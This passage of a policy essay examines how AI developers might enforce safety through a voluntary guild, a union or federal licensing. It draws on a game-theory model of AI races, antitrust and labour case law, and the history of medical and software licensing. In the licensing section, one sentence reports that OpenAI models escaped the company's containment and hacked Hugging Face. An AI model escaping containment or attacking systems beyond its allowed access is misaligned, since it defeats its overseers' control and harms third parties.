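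An AI guild's certificate would be worth much less than an anaesthetist's unless laboratories, insurers or customers asked for it. A laboratory that wanted work the guild had refused would be the least likely to ask for a certificate, and would have strong reason to hide which members had agreed to do the work, as the prisons did.

### When punishment makes a voluntary promise hold

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modelled this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). In their model, teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each can work safely or take risks to go faster. A team that takes risks can win the race, but it loses everything if disaster strikes. Teams then copy whichever approach has been more successful.

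Suppose two teams compete for a prize of 100, and working carelessly is 25% faster than working safely, which means a safety rule slows members by 20%. If both work safely, each can expect 50. If only one takes risks, it always finishes first, and finishing sooner makes the prize worth 125 to it. A 40% chance of disaster lowers that to an expected 75, which is still more than 50. If both take risks, they share the 75 and get 37.5 each. Each team therefore does better by taking risks whatever the other does, but both would get more if they both worked safely than if they both took risks.

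With these numbers, the conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between 20% and about 73%. Above 73%, careless teams fail so often that safe teams win without any rule. Below 20%, society gains more from speed than it loses from accidents. Han and colleagues therefore object to punishing every team that takes risks, because nobody knows the true risk in advance and the penalties could stop useful work.

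They propose letting each team choose whether to make a binding promise to work safely, and punishing only those that promise and break their word. In their simulations, such promises led to good outcomes for society at every level of risk considered, whether other teams or an institution punished violators. This supports a voluntary guild over a blanket ban, as long as the guild can impose a substantial penalty on members that break their promise.

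The example above suggests how reliable the punishment must be. Suppose a team caught breaking its promise loses the race and gets nothing. At a 40% chance of disaster, undetected cheating is worth 75 to a team and keeping the promise is worth 50, so the guild has to catch at least a third of cheats. At 20%, undetected cheating is worth 100, and the guild has to catch at least half. Members who think AI is less dangerous need closer monitoring, because fear of an accident restrains them less.

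The penalty also has to erase the whole speed advantage a team gains by cheating on safety. If it only cut that advantage from 25% to 10%, the team would still finish first and win the prize.

A guild may not be able to punish anyone that severely. The model treats each team as a single decision-maker, so punishing the team slows the work. A guild can punish only its own members, and an expelled developer can keep working at the same speed for the same employer. To slow the team, the remaining members would have to refuse to work with it, which would help only if the team depended on them.

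## What the law permits, and whether a licence could bind non-members

A guild whose members refused to work with an expelled colleague's team could break the law, because US courts have ruled against such collective refusals since at least 1941.

### When a shared refusal is illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, or *per se*, without asking whether they did any good. Price-fixing is the standard example, and boycotts by competitors usually fall into the same group. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Developers who could do the same job compete for it, so a promise among them to refuse it can look like competitors withholding supply.

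The Fashion Originators' Guild of America had much the same enforcement system that an AI guild would want. Its 176 dress manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the guild threatened to cut off their supplies. The guild sent the manufacturers red cards listing uncooperative shops. It also inspected shops, audited its members' books, ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke the rules, in one case $1,500.

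In 1936 these manufacturers sold more than 38% of the women's garments that wholesaled at $6.75 or more, and more than 60% of those at $10.75 or more. The U.S. Supreme Court (1941) held that the boycott was illegal even if the guild had not achieved a complete monopoly. The guild had argued that copying was ruinous and that the boycott benefited workers and consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, had declined to hear much of the guild's evidence, and the Court sided with the commission because the guild had set out to destroy a rival way of doing business.

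An AI guild that only told its own members what to refuse would do less than the dressmakers did. If it also told them to shun companies or colleagues who broke the rule, that would be much more like the red cards.

A guild can break the law with far fewer members. The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members in the 1970s, according to the court opinion on Justia. The United States had about 325,000 registered engineers, according to CaseBriefsCo's *National Society Of Professional Engineers v. United States*, so the society covered at most about 21% of them. Its code of ethics banned competitive bidding, according to NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025). The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, saying that exceptions for potentially dangerous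 goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

A fifth of the profession is far below the pace and rival-team thresholds in the earlier examples, so a guild could get into legal trouble long before it had much control over the work.

Courts have since become more careful about condemning boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court generally reserved automatic condemnation for groups that have market power or control something their competitors need. A small guild would probably have neither, but it might gain both if it signed up most of the people who can lead a training run. Its legal risk would therefore grow as it became more useful.

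The closest case to a guild of developers may be a boycott by lawyers. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor clients, agreed to stop taking new cases until the city paid them more. The city gave in within about two weeks. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal *per se*, even though the lawyers said that better pay would help their clients. The Court had ruled in 1982 that the Constitution protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, but it distinguished the lawyers' boycott because they stood to gain financially.

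Developers who give up pay to refuse unsafe work have a better claim to be acting on principle, so a guild should keep demands for higher pay out of its safety rule. But it can't rely on the distinction between principle and financial interest, because its members also sell their labour in the market they would be restricting. A company that wins an antitrust case can recover three times its losses, and a few weeks' delay at a frontier laboratory could easily cost more than a new guild could pay.

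### O'Keefe's argument for a safety rule

In *Antitrust compliant AI industry self regulation*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe looks for a way to avoid automatic condemnation. He reads the Supreme Court's cases as allowing professions to regulate themselves under the rule of reason if a professional body issues the rule, the rule does not directly affect prices or output, and it is meant to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of what they buy.

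O'Keefe thinks a ban on building unsafe AI could plausibly meet all three. The Supreme Court has already called engineering a learned profession. The ban would stop members from making a defective product, but wouldn't set the product's price or output. And AI engineers know far better than their clients whether a system is safe. In 1999 the Court gave a similar reason, that patients struggle to compare dentists' services, for a full review of a dental association's limits on advertising.

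O'Keefe claims only that a guild has a respectable argument for having its rule judged under the rule of reason, not that the rule would survive that test or be legal. The market failure also has to hurt customers, and correcting it has to benefit them. Reducing the risk to the general public doesn't count. This is awkward for a guild whose main worry is catastrophe, because most victims would not be customers of the company that caused it.

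The case he considers most helpful shows that a guild could get the lenient test and still lose. The American Medical Association (AMA) told doctors not to associate professionally with practitioners it considered unscientific, including chiropractors. In 1983 a federal appeals court said this ban should be judged under the rule of reason, the more lenient test, because the AMA claimed to be protecting patients. The AMA still lost the new trial, and the appeals court upheld that result in 1990.

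The wording of a guild's rule could make a big difference to the second condition. O'Keefe concedes that refusing to make something restrains output in a sense, but argues that it doesn't fix prices to the producers' benefit, which is what courts worry about. This argument works for a promise to stop training a model that has failed a stated test, because the model is arguably defective. It works much less well for a pledge to stop all work on AI capabilities for a fixed number of months, since members would be withholding good work along with bad. The conditional pause proposed in May 2026 therefore looks legally riskier than a permanent testing rule.

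Professional engineers' rules already require them to refuse some work. Under the society's code, an engineer whose employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. The society's ethics board has advised that a computer engineer could not write software to understate pollution from power generators. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to the society's ethical rules except the one over bidding. The lack of other challenges is encouraging, but an employer may have little reason to sue when it can easily replace one engineer.

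He also quotes a 1988 opinion in which the Supreme Court said that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps out members with an economic interest in the result. An AI guild would face less legal risk if independent evaluators designed its test. Its members' lack of an obvious financial interest in refusing work would also help. The insurance discounts that could make membership profitable would weaken this argument, because members would profit from the rule. A guild that wanted more certainty could describe its plan to the Justice Department before anybody signed and ask whether the department intended to challenge it.

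### What a union could do that a guild can't

Unions have a much firmer defence, because Congress exempted them from antitrust law so that courts would stop treating strikes as conspiracies. The exemption covers a union that pursues its members' interests as employees and doesn't combine with businesses. In a 1965 case about coal mining, the Supreme Court said that a union loses its exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on others. A union could ask every laboratory for the same promise, but it would need to be very careful about conditions that tie the laboratories together, such as one that binds each laboratory only after its main rivals have signed.

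The National Labor Relations Act, which governs most private-sector unions, requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". They don't have to bargain over the direction of the business, which probably includes a decision to keep training a risky model. A union would do better to ask that nobody be disciplined for refusing such work, since discipline is clearly a condition of employment. The union may also have a say in some automation, because an employer that brings in AI only to cut labour costs generally has to bargain about it, while one that is changing its line of business does not.

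The Act doesn't protect supervisors. They can join a union, but their employer can dismiss them for it. The test is whether someone has authority to hire, fire, discipline or direct others using independent judgement, so leading a team doesn't automatically make a researcher a supervisor. But a guild that depended on the few people who can run a large training job might find many of them unprotected.

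Ordinary staff who strike can still lose their posts. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been free to hire permanent replacements for staff who strike over pay or other economic demands. The strikers then go on a priority list for future vacancies. If they strike over an unfair labour practice, such as the sacking of union organisers, the employer has to give them their jobs back when the strike ends. In an economic strike, staff are best protected when the employer can't find replacements. The law would therefore give the least help to members of a small guild, who need it most because they are the easiest to replace.

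The Act also bans secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures a neutral company to stop dealing with someone else. If staff at a cloud provider refused to run training jobs for a reckless laboratory, their union could easily break this rule. The ban applies even when the union's motives are good. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union, in protest at its invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this was an illegal secondary boycott, but in a related case it ruled that a federal court could not simply order the dockers back to work.

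People who know this law disagree about how discouraging it is. In 2026 a forum writer reviewed most of these obstacles and was pessimistic about a union for AI safety. The labour lawyer Matt Bruenig largely disagreed, and the writer then added a note that Bruenig had made a union seem more possible. There is good reason to lean towards the optimistic view, because although the law limits what a union can force an employer to discuss, a laboratory may agree to bargain about anything, including safety. Staff who are hard to replace may get such an agreement even if the laboratory has no legal duty to bargain about safety.

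California law matters too, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. The state voids most contracts that restrain people from working in a lawful profession, so a Californian court probably wouldn't enforce a promise not to do the refused work for a year after leaving the guild. But Californian employers cannot legally punish staff for refusing to take part in illegal activity, and a 2025 state law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who refused to help break a commitment in such a framework might have a claim even without a guild, but only while the company kept that commitment in the framework.

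#### Staff in London

In Britain, competition law applies to agreements between businesses, and employees don't count as businesses. A guild of salaried developers would therefore face less legal risk there than in the United States, although the law could still apply to self-employed consultants.

British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only when its members are in dispute with their own employer, mainly over matters such as their terms of employment. In 1977 a union of BBC staff threatened to block the broadcast of a football final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first demanded a contract term allowing staff to refuse such broadcasts. A later judge doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into a trade dispute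 so easily. The organisers at DeepMind want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, which is very similar to the term Denning described.

If DeepMind's staff held a lawful strike, they would have better protection than American strikers. Dismissing them for taking part would be automatically unfair, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 removes a twelve-week limit on that protection. But Britain bans nearly all sympathy strikes, so DeepMind's union could not lawfully call its members out on strike at another laboratory that had no dispute with its own staff.

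### Sharma's proposal for a licence

Neither antitrust law nor union law gives a guild power over developers who never join. A licence would bind them too. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because developers who refuse work that the law forbids are only obeying the law.

Sharma (2025) sets out the most detailed proposal. States usually license professions, but AI crosses state borders easily, so Congress would create a federal licensing board. The board would include members of the public as well as engineers. It would set the requirements for a licence, which could include a degree, an examination or some years of experience. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) leaves those details to the board.

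The board would first have to decide what counts as building AI. Sharma says training a model must count, but asks whether compiling the training data or testing the model should too. She would leave the answer to the board so that the definition could change with the technology. In medicine, nurse practitioners now do work that once only physicians could do, and an AI board might similarly create several levels of licence.

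She would exempt research laboratories and open-source communities. She argues that engineers who explore the technology aren't building systems for the public, just as physicians who study new treatments in a laboratory aren't practising medicine. This exemption would leave a serious gap for a guild worried about frontier models, because a company could argue that everything it does before releasing a model is research. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from the company's containment, so a model can do damage before anybody sells it. A licence meant to prevent that would have to cover large training runs whatever their purpose.

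Licensed engineers would have to follow technical and ethical standards, which Sharma wants to be far more detailed than existing codes. Her model is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing proposals and inviting public criticism. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. Penalties would range from extra training, fines and probation to loss of the licence.

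Large teams make it hard to decide whom to blame, and she borrows a solution from civil engineering. After a hotel walkway collapsed in Kansas City in 1981 and killed 114 people, one engineer argued that each person in the process was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, and held the engineer whose seal approves the final design responsible for all of it. An AI profession could likewise hold whoever gives final approval to a model responsible for everything from the data to the safety tests.

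Engineers would also face malpractice suits from people harmed by their systems, including people who had never been customers. A court would ask whether the engineer had followed the profession's customary practice, as judged by other experts. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to push engineers into risky work. An engineer could also object to a manager's order on the grounds that it amounted to malpractice. Similarly, a hospital can't make a physician see twice as many patients if care would suffer.

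Customary practice could be a weak standard in this field, though. Under her proposal, an engineer who followed a minority view would be safe from liability as long as responsible experts supported it. If several respected researchers thought it acceptable to continue training after a failed test, a developer who did so could probably cite them in its defence. Malpractice law would then protect conduct that a guild wanted to stop, unless the licensing board had banned it.

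Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) notes that scholars hardly agree on what duties the people who build AI owe the public. Choi thinks courts should for now apply strict liability, which makes those responsible pay for harm however careful they were. He thinks malpractice liability could come later, for work that requires judgement and on which experts can't agree. Sharma replies that the lack of agreed standards is a reason to create a profession, because a profession would have to develop them. Both may be right, since courts could apply strict liability while a profession agreed on its standards.

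Sharma warns that licensing boards can keep out competitors, set low standards or fail to enforce their standards, and she cites complaints that state medical boards are understaffed and poorly funded. Boards can also break antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed the FTC to act against North Carolina's dental board. Practising dentists controlled the board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. Sharma suggests giving a licensing board as many non-practising members as practising ones, funding it properly, and perhaps letting the FTC enforce its standards.

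Enforcement matters because a licence provides coverage but doesn't guarantee compliance. If one licensed engineer's approval is enough to release a model, the employer only has to find one who will give it. If each of a hundred licence-holders had a 99% chance of refusing, the employer would still succeed more often than not, just as it would against a voluntary guild with 99% coverage.

### How American doctors came to need a licence

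Early American medical societies had the same problem with coverage that an AI guild would have. After independence, many state legislatures authorised them to issue licences. According to Healthcare Economist's *Licensure Supply of Medical Services* (2006), a summary of the sociologist Paul Starr's history of the profession, societies with strict entry standards stayed too small to outlaw quacks or stop price competition, while those that admitted more practitioners found it harder to claim they stood for quality.

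In 1870 no state licensed physicians (Sandvick, *Licensing American Physicians*, 2013), and the country had about 62,000 of them. Ronald Hamowy's *The Development of Medical Licensing Laws* estimates that about 8,000, or 13%, were homeopaths and eclectics, the main rivals of orthodox doctors. By 1900 almost every state and territory had some form of licensing. Orthodox doctors led the campaign, partly to push their rivals aside, but they often had to compromise with those rivals to get a law passed. Many of the new laws followed one in West Virginia, and the system depended on the US Supreme Court's approval, according to Cascade's *Tell Me Mohr*.

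The AMA was still small at that point. It had 8,400 members in 1900 and more than 70,000 by 1910, according to *The 1900s Medicine and Health*. The AMA's first directory, in 1906, listed over 128,000 licensed physicians in the United States and Canada. Measured against that figure, membership rose from about 7% of physicians in 1900 to about 55% in 1910. These percentages are rough because the directory dates from 1906 and includes Canadians. The 7% also understates how organised doctors were, because many belonged only to state or local societies. The AMA reorganised during this decade to bring those societies closer.

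Doctors got their licensing laws before most of them belonged to the national association, so an AI guild might not need a majority of developers to persuade a legislature. Growth in membership and the spread of licensing overlapped, but the numbers don't show that either caused the other.

The laws took much longer to give doctors control over who could practise. As states raised their requirements, new medical schools opened whose graduates met them. According to Healthcare Economist, the profession could restrict entry only after the Flexner report of 1910, when the AMA gained control over educational standards. That was 63 years after the AMA was founded and about 40 years after the main wave of licensing laws began. Sharma says that professionalising AI engineers could take years, which seems optimistic given this history. Unlike AI developers, doctors sold their services mostly to individual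 patients, so they rarely had to persuade a powerful employer to accept the licence.

### A licensing exam that 81 people took

Software engineering is a more recent and much less encouraging test. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022). The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing as "premature" and doubted that it would make software more reliable.

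A national exam followed in 2013. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), two other engineering bodies and the Texas licensing board had developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Its first five sittings attracted 81 candidates, about 16 a year, in a country with more than a million software developers. Only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it decided to end this one after the April 2019 sitting.

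Hadley blames limited interest outside Texas, broad exemptions within Texas and weak enforcement, and doubts that licensing AI developers would go better. American engineering laws commonly exempt people who work on their own employer's products, and an AI licence with the same exemption would cover almost no one at a frontier laboratory.

The failure is less informative about a compulsory licence. Few people took the software exam because few needed the qualification to get a job. If the law had required it of every software engineer, many would have taken the exam, though many would probably have objected. The failure does show that a voluntary certificate won't spread merely because a respectable body offers it, so an AI guild could not count on starting with a certificate and turning it into a legal requirement later.

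### Work beyond a licence's reach

No country can license developers who work elsewhere. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 people able to do frontier work are in the United States, and an American licence binds all of them. Worldwide coverage would be 67%, below the 75% pace threshold calculated earlier for the middle case, and the 1,000 people abroad could still staff ten teams of 100. A company with offices in several countries could also give its overseas staff the work its American staff refused.

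Congress could extend the licence's reach to foreign companies by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained. The rule would do little about models that a company uses only internally, or about open-weight models that people download from abroad.

A licence also applies only to people. If AI agents carry out most of a training run, a company may need very few licensed engineers, and it could choose the most compliant ones. Sharma's rule about final approval would at least make one of them responsible for what the agents did. But one person might struggle to check the work of thousands of agents, and the board would have to decide how much checking the engineer must do before signing.

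Governments have shown more interest in licensing the people who inspect AI than the people who build it. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let the public report misconduct. The enrolment system resembles a professional register, but developers wouldn't have to join it. Sharma's broader idea has reached Congress only as a proposal mentioned by a witness at a Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

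A register of auditors could still help a guild find an outside judge for its stated test, because a registered auditor could lose its registration for misconduct. But the employer might choose and pay the auditor, so the guild would also want a say in the appointment.
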